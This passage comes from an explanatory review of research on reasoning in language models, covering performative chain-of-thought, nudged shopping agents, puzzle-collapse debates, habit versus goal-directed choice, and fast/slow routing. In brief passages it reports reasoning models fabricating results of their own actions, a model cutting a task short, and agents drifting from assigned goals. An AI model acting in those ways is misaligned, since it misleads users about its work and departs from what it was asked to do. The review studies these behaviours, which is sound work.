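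The Python example also shows why "performative" is a risky label. If the question had been about version 2, the same check would have confirmed the first answer, and the reasoning would have looked performative. A person who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total was still checking it the second time. When an early answer matches the final one, we know that the later steps did not change the answer on that occasion, but not whether they could have. The monitor also measures when the text reveals an answer, which may be long after the text has affected that answer.

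Signs of reconsideration were also related to the model's internal confidence, as estimated by the probe. In the DeepSeek-R1 responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Neither these moments nor changes in the probe's prediction consistently came first, so the researchers can't say which causes which.

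A more practical measure is how much text a model could leave out. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions with 68% fewer tokens. On the harder science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy, but with only 50% fewer tokens.

Model size matters as well as question difficulty, since a small model may need written steps to answer a question that a large one can answer without them. In the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on the recall questions and became accurate mainly in the second half of the reasoning. We therefore can't put a reasoning model in a single category, because it may answer one question from what it can compute in a pass or two and deliberate over the next.

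### Do shortcuts lose their hold?

Dual-process theory predicts that people who think harder will make fewer errors from mental shortcuts. Puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem are no longer a good test of this in language models, since ChatGPT-4 rarely gave the intuitive wrong answer even without written reasoning. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) instead used an online shop, where language models operating a web browser each had to buy six groceries, choosing between two products for each one.

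The study ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning switched off for half the agents and set to high for the other half. Some agents saw a shop in which one product was already selected, and others saw a note that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers classed the preselected product as a Type 1 nudge, because accepting it takes no thought, and the note as a Type 2 nudge, because it works only if the agent takes it into account. They varied which product the nudge promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the promoted product about half the time.

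| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Note about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning reduced the influence of the preselected product, as the theory predicts, but slightly increased the influence of the note. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what an agent is susceptible to but does not remove its susceptibility.

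The first effect is real but small on average, and agents with high reasoning still accepted the preselected product 86% of the time. The effect also varied widely between models. Reasoning lowered the acceptance rate of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 84% to 48%, the rate expected of an agent that ignores the preselection. The smaller model in the same family changed much less.

The second effect is harder to count as a bias. If two cartons of milk look equally good, choosing the one that other customers liked better is sensible, and a careful shopper would notice the note. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted that more reasoning would make agents follow the note more often. To test for error, researchers could attach the note to a plainly worse product, such as a more expensive carton of the same milk, and see whether agents that reason still choose it.

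Switching off reasoning may also leave some deliberation in place, because every agent still took many actions. These ranged from browsing the categories to reviewing its basket on a summary page, where it could still change its choices. The comparison is therefore between multi-step agents that write more reasoning and ones that write less.

### The "illusion of thinking"

The best-known critique of reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested them on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent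 unless their own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-difficulty puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, all of them failed completely, as did OpenAI's o3-mini.

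The comparison on medium-difficulty puzzles is good evidence that deliberation helps. Both versions had the same total number of tokens, so the one without reasoning could make many short attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. This was enough to match the reasoning version on MATH-500 but not on the medium puzzles, where steps that built on one another did better than independent attempts. In its reasoning on these puzzles, Claude also tended to produce wrong solutions before the right one.

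Two other findings led Shojaee and colleagues to doubt that the models reason in a general way. As puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more, but near the point of failure they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help either, although they then only had to carry it out.

Lawsen (2025) objected to the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models got a zero for not finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a full list of moves for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Lawsen also quotes a model that stopped partway "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints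 the moves for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

These objections remove some of the failures. They don't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen also points out that small slips add up over a long answer, but they don't add up fast enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If we suppose that it succeeded 95% of the time, the same rate of slips over 255 moves would still leave it with

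0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66

or 66% correct, when its accuracy was in fact close to zero. It must have made more errors per move as the list grew, stopped early, or lost track of the procedure.

The program does not fully settle the question either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could write the solution from memory. Carrying out a known procedure for hundreds of moves also tests endurance more than deliberation. River Crossing requires the solver to search for a safe order. Claude failed it with only three pairs, typically making an illegal move after about four moves, although that puzzle can be solved in 11. Neither the impossible cases nor the token limit can explain this failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such puzzles in training. If so, the models' reasoning depends more on familiar examples than its form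 suggests.

*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) uses dual-process theory to defend the models. It compares the drop in reasoning length on the hardest puzzles to people giving up on a task that is too hard for them. In a 1966 experiment, people's pupils widened as they held more digits in memory and narrowed again once there were too many. The paper suggests that the easiest puzzles suit System 1, the medium ones benefit from System 2, and on the hardest ones the model sensibly withdraws its effort. It offers this explanation as a hypothesis and predicts that periods of "rest" might restore a model's performance.

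The curves look alike, but people give up to spare themselves effort. None of the rewards that DeepSeek describes for R1 penalizes length, so it is unclear what the model would gain by stopping. It is also unclear what rest could restore, since a model with fixed weights starts each new conversation in the same state however many problems it has attempted. A better test of the hypothesis would vary the stakes while keeping the puzzle the same. People who give up because a task isn't worth the effort should try harder for a larger reward, but a model that merely cuts long lists short should not.

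The dispute concerns models from early 2025, and the point of collapse differed among them. Lawsen's trials with the 15-disk program included newer models, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Later models can also do more without written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra's results showed, so a puzzle that required deliberation in 2025 may no longer require it.

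## Language-model agents tested for habit and goal-directed choice

Cutting a model's reasoning short can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning, but not which outcome, if any, the model is pursuing. When a language model acts, by calling tools, moving through a maze or choosing between options for reward, researchers can also ask whether it chooses actions for the outcomes it expects, and whether it would stop if those outcomes lost their value. Most of the evidence comes from small tasks borrowed from psychology, and it addresses the first question much better than the second.

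### The two-step task in a prompt

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) presents the two-step task to GPT-3 as text. After each choice, the choice and its result were added to the prompt. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about the rewards only from this record. Binz and Schulz found signs of model-based choice.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. An agent that treats the last reward as a cue can produce the same signs, and GPT-3's training data may have included descriptions of the task. Binz and Schulz's other tests gave reason to worry about familiar material. GPT-3 solved a version of Wason's card puzzle by choosing A and 7, but when they listed the same four cards in a different order, it chose A and K. The two-step task has new outcomes in every run, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the right choices, but it could have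 learned from its training text how people behave in such experiments.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the learning signal inside a model. They gave Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task. The first choice, left or right, earned nothing but fully determined the next state, where a second choice earned a reward. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with choices made at random in the first seven rounds. It often found the best pair of choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

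Demircan and colleagues then compared three models of Llama's choices, scoring each on its prediction error, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a version that used only immediate reward scored 2,864. A model that repeated frequent actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. So Llama's choices were not just repetition, as habits are in Miller's account. But none of the three models was a planner, and because the task had no unlikely transitions, a planner and a model-free chooser would make the same choices after a few rounds.

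The evidence from inside the network is stronger. For each of Llama's 80 layers, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that redescribes the layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The activity of one feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's prediction error. It also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the transitions halfway through a game.

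Setting this feature to zero before each choice made Llama do significantly worse and made its choices look less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least correlated with prediction error in the same layer did not make the choices look less like Q-learning. This control is fairly weak, since a feature unrelated to prediction error may do little in this task. Forcing the first feature to a strongly negative value also made later layers track the stored values and prediction errors less closely, as expected if those layers use it.

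Another of their experiments suggests that Llama is not a model-free chooser. They gave Llama a sequence of 401 names produced by a random walk through a network of 15 places in three clusters. Llama received no rewards and only had to predict the next name. Its features matched a successor representation, the stored table of states expected later, better than a table of direct links between places (0.62 compared with 0.49). The prediction errors that train a successor representation also appeared clearly, with a correlation of 0.60. Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

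Prediction errors can therefore teach a model which places follow which, as well as which actions are rewarded. An agent that has learned the order of the places can respond as soon as a reward changes. On the reward task, Llama's learning within a prompt seems to be model-free. That term does not describe Llama's training, which consisted of predicting text, and the result on this task does not establish how flexibly Llama would choose.

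### Predicting people without working like them

A good fit to human choices is even weaker evidence about mechanism when developers have trained the model to produce that fit. In 2025, Marcel Binz and others introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. They proposed it as a candidate unified model of human cognition. Centaur predicts human choices in the two-step task, even when a story about magic carpets replaces the spaceship story used in training. When it performs the task itself, its runs range from model-free to model-based in proportions similar to those found in people.

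Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that none of this shows Centaur chooses as people do, because many mechanisms can turn the same history of choices into the same next choice. To support this, they tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general language models that had no special training on human choices.

The table gives each predictor's average score per choice, −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to what the person did. Lower scores are better. The last column converts the average back into a probability.

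| Predictor | Score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, given the outcomes | 0.54 | 58% |
| The four other general models, given the outcomes | 0.55–0.58 | 56–58% |
| A reinforcement-learning model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without the outcomes | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, without the outcomes | 0.69 | 50% |
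| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues gave the general models a file listing, for every trial, where each spaceship would go and which aliens would give treasure. The people in the experiment had to learn this by trial and error. Without the current trial's rewards, the two models the researchers retested did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a chooser given the outcomes in advance can score nearly as well as one that learns from experience, which supports the argument about mechanism, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models can do what Centaur does. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers estimated the general models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the network.

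They also scored Centaur against four requirements drawn from theories of how people do the task. Centaur met only the requirement to keep information available between the first choice and the reward. It failed the requirement to learn step by step from feedback because its weights don't change during the task, and the requirement to combine transition probabilities with values because it has no explicit component that does this. It failed the fourth because it lacks the narrow limits of human working memory.

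It is too early to count the first two of these as failures. The Sokoban network DRC plans without an explicit planner, and Demircan and colleagues found prediction errors in a close relative of Centaur whose weights were also fixed. Centaur may or may not contain something similar, and finding out would require identifying the same kind of features in Centaur itself and intervening on them.

### A devaluation experiment for agents

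Outcome devaluation would test more directly whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose such an experiment with a language-model agent, but they have not run it. (Marc-André Schulz is not the Eric Schulz who tested GPT-3.) Schulz and Scheuber are interested in compulsive behaviour, where psychologists disagree about whether people persist because their goal-directed control is weak or because their habits are too strong.

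The proposed experiment goes as follows:

1. Reward an agent for giving particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one of the outcomes worthless, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent.
3. Test the agent without feedback.
4. Check whether it knows which response earns which outcome.
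5. If possible, silence the pathway inside the network that leads from the cue straight to the response, and test again.

Suppose a red signal calls for tool A, which earns copper tokens, and a blue signal calls for tool B, which earns silver tokens. In the silent version, the experimenters could give the agent copper tokens that no longer bring reward, without letting it use tool A. This corresponds to feeding a rat grain in another cage and then making it ill. If this phase changes the agent's weights, a control copy should go through the same phase with copper tokens that still bring reward, because extra training alone might change how the agent responds.

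For the instructed version, the message should say that copper is worthless without mentioning tool A. The agent then has to know that tool A earns copper in order to stop using it, whereas it could simply obey a direct instruction to stop. If the prompt contains a written record of the agent's training, though, the agent might find the connection there.

The two explanations of persistence make different predictions:

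| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief compared with long training | The agent persists about equally after both | The agent persists only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Intact |
| Silencing the path from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

The test in the last row is the counterpart of damaging a rat's dorsolateral striatum. Schulz and Scheuber rely on it most because a language model, unlike a rat, is trained on text about habits. The model may persist after long practice because that text describes people doing so.

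They suggest two controls for this. One is a *told copy*, the same agent before training, given a verbal description of the training history. If the copy persists in the same way, reading about the training was enough to produce the result. The experimenters must first show that the copy can use such a description on some other task, since otherwise its failure to persist would mean nothing. The other control is to have language models from other developers predict the result in advance. If they predict it correctly, the result could come from a model continuing a familiar story.

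This worry is realistic. Schulz and Scheuber applied the second control to an earlier study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a trauma, and less anxious ones after reading a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the size of both changes for a human reader. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies, and none of those on models trained on text had used either control.

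Silencing a pathway avoids the problem because the text the agent reads stays the same. But it requires finding separate habitual and goal-directed components, which a language model may not have. Schulz and Scheuber accept that this part of the experiment would be impossible without them.

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents drifting from their assigned goals, somewhat resembles devaluation by instruction. It included simulations in which agents managed investments and their goal switched, for instance between making profits and reducing emissions. When the switch was the only pressure on them, models that stated a drifted goal at the end nearly always described a mixture of the two goals. But giving an agent a new goal differs from making an outcome worthless, and an agent's description of its goal may not match what controls its choices.

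### Using the abilities it has

An agent that fails to reach a goal may be unable to reach it, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources towards a given goal, and calculate it as

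GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement was typically off by 10%. The model could take unlimited measurements. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

The researchers also gave each model the separate task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would get it to 17 cm but its towers average 16, then

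GD = (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

A model that measures badly can still score 1, as long as it does as well as its measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in early 2025. Most scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Longer prompts did not explain the decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities.

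The method assumes that a short task reveals a model's full ability and that the model understands how the parts of the longer task fit together. To help models meet the second assumption, the researchers had to hint in three of the four main tasks that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. A low score could also come from a competing goal, such as a trained preference for finishing quickly. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions, so the findings may not apply to later agents.

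This kind of goal-directedness also differs from the psychologists' kind. An agent trained to measure every block 20 times, whatever the task, could score 1 by habit. Everitt and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when they tried to gauge persistence by the number of measurements. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

One of their smaller experiments comes closer to devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first message improved its towers and the second made them worse. The second message says the outcome has no value, so a goal-directed agent should put in less effort. But discouraging words may also lead to careless work in the model's training text, which is the problem Schulz and Scheuber's controls are meant to catch.

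### Acting on a blurred map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took a different approach to separating ability from effort. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text and could reason before each step. An agent that turns the wrong way might not be pursuing the goal, or it might be heading for where it mistakenly believes the goal is. To distinguish these cases, the researchers tried to infer the model's beliefs from its internal activity.

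In the first tests, which were of behaviour, the model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model was less sensible about useless keys. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. This looks like a response to the key as a cue, regardless of its current use, although the model left the key alone in most runs without a door.

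The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The reconstructed maps were right for about 70% to 75% of squares. They were vague about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers worked out the best move for each step on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were good moves on that map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

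Some of that 58% could be due to chance. In nearly open grids, two directions are often equally good, and moving the goal by one square can turn almost any mistake into a good move. In those grids, 88% of mistakes counted as good moves according to the blurred map, compared with only 37% in mazes, where usually just one direction is right. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the blurred map did in almost every condition. If the map accurately showed what the model believed, it should have been the better predictor.

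Probes of the model's activity after reasoning reconstructed only 60% of the squares, but they predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before reasoning. Probes of the activity before reasoning were better at predicting sequences of five or more moves, though they still got the first five moves right in only 7% of cases. The model seems to represent the route roughly before it reasons, and little more than the next step afterward.

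Interventions did not confirm that the map controls the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. Replacing every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about how the model uses its map. In DRC, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent by altering its plan.

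Neither this study nor the one by Everitt and colleagues changed the value of reaching the goal. The grid would be well suited to testing the effect of such a change. Researchers could include two goals with stated values and make one worthless after the model had set off towards it. They could then check whether the probes showed a new route before the model took its next step.

### Where the agent ends

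All these experiments treat the language model as the agent, but a deployed agent also includes a program that runs the model. In the usual arrangement, described in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the program assembles a prompt from the user's request, the available tools and any saved memory. The model writes what to do next, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The program also controls what the agent saves to memory, when it retries and when it stops. The "cut" in the title is the boundary between model and program, by analogy with Descartes' division of mind from body.

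*The Cartesian Cut* does not sort agents into habitual and goal-directed ones, but the boundary it describes can change how one should classify them. Take an agent that books a weekly trip to a client. The train costs £40 and is late 10% of the time, and the bus costs £15 and is late 40% of the time. Arriving late costs the company £100 in lost business. The expected costs are

train: 40 + 0.1 × 100 = £50

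bus: 15 + 0.4 × 100 = £55

so the agent has always booked the train. Then the client relaxes the schedule, and arriving late costs only £20:

train: 40 + 0.1 × 20 = £42

bus: 15 + 0.4 × 20 = £23

Arriving on time has lost most of its value, so the agent should switch to the bus. Whether it switches, and what that indicates about its control, depends on which parts one includes.

| What one tests | What it books | What the booking shows |
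|---|---|---|
| The model, without news of the change | Train | Nothing about its control, because it could not have known |
| The model, with the new cost in its prompt | Train or bus | If it switches, the model itself can take the new value into account |
| The model with a memory file containing the new cost and a tool that calculates expected costs | Bus | The whole system is goal-directed, even if the model only copies the cheaper option |
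| The same system when the tool fails and the program books the traveller's most frequent journey | Train | The system has a habit, stored outside the model |

In the last case, the program would still book the train even if the model had written excellent reasons for taking the bus, because the program had booked the train most often. In Miller's account, habits form through this kind of repetition. Deleting the file of past journeys would remove the habit, but retraining the model would not.

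The boundary between an agent's program and its model also moves, because developers increasingly train models by reward on whole sequences of tool use, according to *The Cartesian Cut*. The model's weights then determine choices the program used to make, such as which tool to call, when to stop and how to recover from an error. Small changes to the prompt format or to how the program saves memory can also alter what an agent does, so a devaluation result for one version may not hold for another. Researchers testing a deployed agent therefore need to freeze its program along with its weights, and control what enters its memory between the devaluation and the test.

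## Systems that decide when to think longer

The travel-booking agent could either calculate what each journey would cost or rebook the most frequent one out of habit. Its program chose between them with a crude rule, which was to use the habit when the tool failed. Any system with more than one kind of control needs such a rule. *Arbitration* is the process that decides which kind of control acts, or how long to think before acting.

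A system with a fast process and a slow one needs some way to determine when the quick answer is good enough. The difference in speed can't determine this, because the slow process would never affect anything if the first answer always won, and the system would gain nothing from the fast process if it always waited for the slow answer.

### Two theories of arbitration

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever controller's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain. Stored values are uncertain because they are updated slowly while old experience loses relevance, and a planner's estimates are uncertain because each step of its search adds some error.

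Giving control to the less uncertain system can explain why habit takes over some actions and not others. Suppose that after long training, each stored value has an uncertainty (variance) of 0.010. The planner's uncertainty is 0.004 from gaps in its knowledge, plus 0.004 for each step it searches. Going to the food tray is one step from the food, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.008 and it keeps control. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.012 and the stored value takes over. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, the planner was less uncertain about both actions early in training, when the stored values were based on little experience.

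Heavily trained rats seem to show this difference. In one experiment, their visits to the tray remained sensitive to devaluation, although lever pressing usually becomes a habit after that much training. Daw and colleagues admit that this evidence is weaker than the rest, because the effect was significant only when they combined several groups of rats.

The uncertainty rule takes no account of what is at stake. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argue that people plan when the expected gain from planning exceeds its cost. In its simplest form, the rule is to think longer if

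(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Here p₀ is the chance of success with the quick answer, p₁ is the chance after more thought, V is the value of success, and c is the value lost by thinking, including time and working memory that another task could have used. Suppose V is 10 points and c is 1. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% gains 0.20 × 10 = 2 points, so thinking longer is worthwhile. Raising it from 95% to 96% gains only 0.1 points, so the quick answer is better.

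If this is right, people should plan more when the stakes go up. Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% gains 0.5 points on a 10-point task but 2.5 on a 50-point task. The original two-step task is poorly suited to testing this, because planning earns no more there than model-free choice. Kool and colleagues therefore built a version in which planning earns more points. Each trial starts in one of two states, and both offer a choice between the same two second states. A planner can use what it learned from one starting state when it begins in the other, whereas a model-free chooser has to learn about each separately. The correlation between how much people planned and how much they earned was 0.55 in this version, compared with 0.10 in the original.

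They then multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen trials and told participants the stakes at the start of each trial. Participants planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task but not in the original one, so they were not just trying harder whenever they could win more money. In the original task, p₁ − p₀ is about zero, so multiplying the rewards by five still leaves almost no benefit to planning.

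Uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain this result, because multiplying every reward by five doesn't make either controller more accurate. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that reliability may still matter alongside costs and benefits.

A problem for the cost-benefit account is how a system can know p₁ before thinking. Some models calculate the expected gain in detail, but that calculation may be as demanding as the planning it is meant to avoid. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain uses model-free learning to track how much reward each controller has earned in a task, and subtracts a fixed cost for planning. Deciding whether to plan would then mean looking up stored values. Such an arbitrator would probably adapt slowly if planning suddenly stopped being worthwhile, just as a rat relying on stored values adapts slowly when its food becomes worthless.

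### A separate controller

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design that gives arbitration to a separate program called the metacognitive controller. It works like this:

1. One or more fast solvers answer every problem from past experience and report how confident they are.
2. The controller makes a quick check based on the answer, the solver's confidence and its past record. If the answer is good enough, or there is no time for a slow solver, the controller accepts it.
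3. If the answer fails the check and the task requires a fully correct one, the controller calls a slow solver.
4. If the task tolerates imperfect answers, the controller compares the expected gain from the slow solver with its cost, and calls it only if the gain is larger.

The fourth step is a cost-benefit rule like the one Kool and colleagues propose for people. The quick check saves computation because the controller makes the full comparison only when it has to. The controller also estimates the benefit of thinking from experience. Between problems, it reworks some of its old solutions using only the slow solver, and if the results are better, it becomes more likely to call the slow solver in future.

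In one experiment, SOFAI had to cross a grid to a goal without knowing where the goal was or which squares and moves carried penalties. The fast solver chose the move with the best record on earlier routes. The slow solver, a model of human choice, weighed each possible move by how quickly and how safely it seemed to lead to the goal. The table gives averages over ten grids, with 500 routes on each.

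| Solver | Penalty per route | Steps per route | Time (slow solver = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 622 | 21.6 | 11 |
| Slow solver alone | 208 | 11.5 | 100 |
| SOFAI | 156 | 16.3 | 42 |

The article claims that SOFAI beat both solvers on all three measures, but the figures show this only for penalties. Its routes were longer than the slow solver's, and it took longer than the fast one. Penalties varied greatly between routes. Still, SOFAI incurred the lowest penalties in less than half the slow solver's time. It switched between the solvers for about 150 routes and then relied mostly on the fast one. The article compares this shift to people acquiring a skill.

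The second experiment used standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans, and the slow solver was one of two conventional planning programs. The controller simulated each plan Plansformer proposed and rejected any that did not achieve every goal. It then estimated from similar problems whether the slow solver had time to find a better plan. SOFAI did better than Plansformer alone. Its advantage over one of the conventional planners was largest on problems that the planner could not solve within the 60-second limit. On easier problems, that planner already found the best plans by itself.

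*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applies the same design to finding a path around obstacles. A neural network proposes a path, and the program calls a slow solver only if a simulation shows that the path hits something or misses the goal. The network is then trained on the paths the slow solver finds, much as AlphaGo Zero's network is trained on the results of its searches.

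In both planning systems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so the controller can judge a fast answer without relying on the solver's confidence. Most questions people ask a chatbot cannot be checked as easily.

### A router between models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a *router* to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose based on the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, which responses people preferred, and when users switched models themselves.

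SOFAI's controller receives a fast answer before it decides, whereas this router decided from the conversation alone. The router's training signals also mixed answer quality with users' preferences. A user who switched to the fast model may have found the slow one unnecessary, or may just have disliked waiting.

OpenAI soon removed the router for many users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The headline gives cost as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. The value of c in the formula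 depends on whose money or time it measures, so a company, a hurried user and a patient one may each want a different threshold.

According to the system card, OpenAI planned to combine the two models' abilities in one. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI listed a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both the default for Free and Go users and the model behind their "Think" option. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users can no longer use the company's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default.

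### One model that sets its own thinking

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes *adaptive thinking*, in which Claude itself, with no separate router, determines whether to write out reasoning before answering a request and how much. A simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a difficult bug leads to long reasoning. Claude can also think between tool calls, so an unexpected result can prompt more reasoning.

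Developers can influence this with an *effort* setting, which has five levels:

| Effort | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| Low | Keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks a moderate amount and may skip it for simple questions |
| High (the default) | Almost always thinks, and thinks deeply about complex tasks |
| Extra high | Always thinks deeply |
| Max | Always thinks, with no limit on depth |

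At the top two effort levels, the model always thinks and chooses only how much. The effort level is guidance and doesn't guarantee a specific number of tokens. A separate limit caps the combined length of the reasoning and the answer, so a model that thinks for too long may run out of room to answer.

Instructions in a message also affect whether Claude thinks longer. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages thinking, and asking Claude to think hard encourages it. The program that runs an agent can therefore ask for more thought when the agent is planning and less for routine confirmations. Anthropic warns that the exact wording can matter and advises developers to measure the effect on their own tasks.

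When Claude begins a response, it has not yet written any reasoning, so the choice to start thinking has to come from a forward pass. This resembles Kool and colleagues' proposal that a quick process decides whether to use a slow one. It also fits Hanna and Corrado's account of thinking as an action that a model learns to take when it is worthwhile. But Anthropic doesn't explain in the documentation how it trained the choice, so we can't say whether the model does anything like weighing the benefits of thinking against the effort, or has just learned which kinds of request usually call for thought. One could test this by changing the stated value of a correct answer while keeping the question the same, as Kool and colleagues did with people.

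### Too much thought and too little

Reasoning models often think more than they need to, as Shojaee and colleagues found on easy puzzles and Boppana and colleagues on recall questions.

It is harder to show that a model thought too little. The models in Shojaee's tests wrote less on the hardest puzzles, but that was a mistake only if writing more would have helped. Under a cost-benefit rule, an agent should give up quickly on a hopeless problem, even though it is very uncertain of the answer.

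*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that chooses between fast and slow reasoning based on four features of a question, including the model's uncertainty and whether the question spans several fields. The researchers estimated how often it chose wrongly by comparing fast and slow answers afterwards. The router picked the better mode for 87.3% of questions, sent 8.2% to slow reasoning unnecessarily, and sent 4.5% to fast reasoning when they needed more thought.

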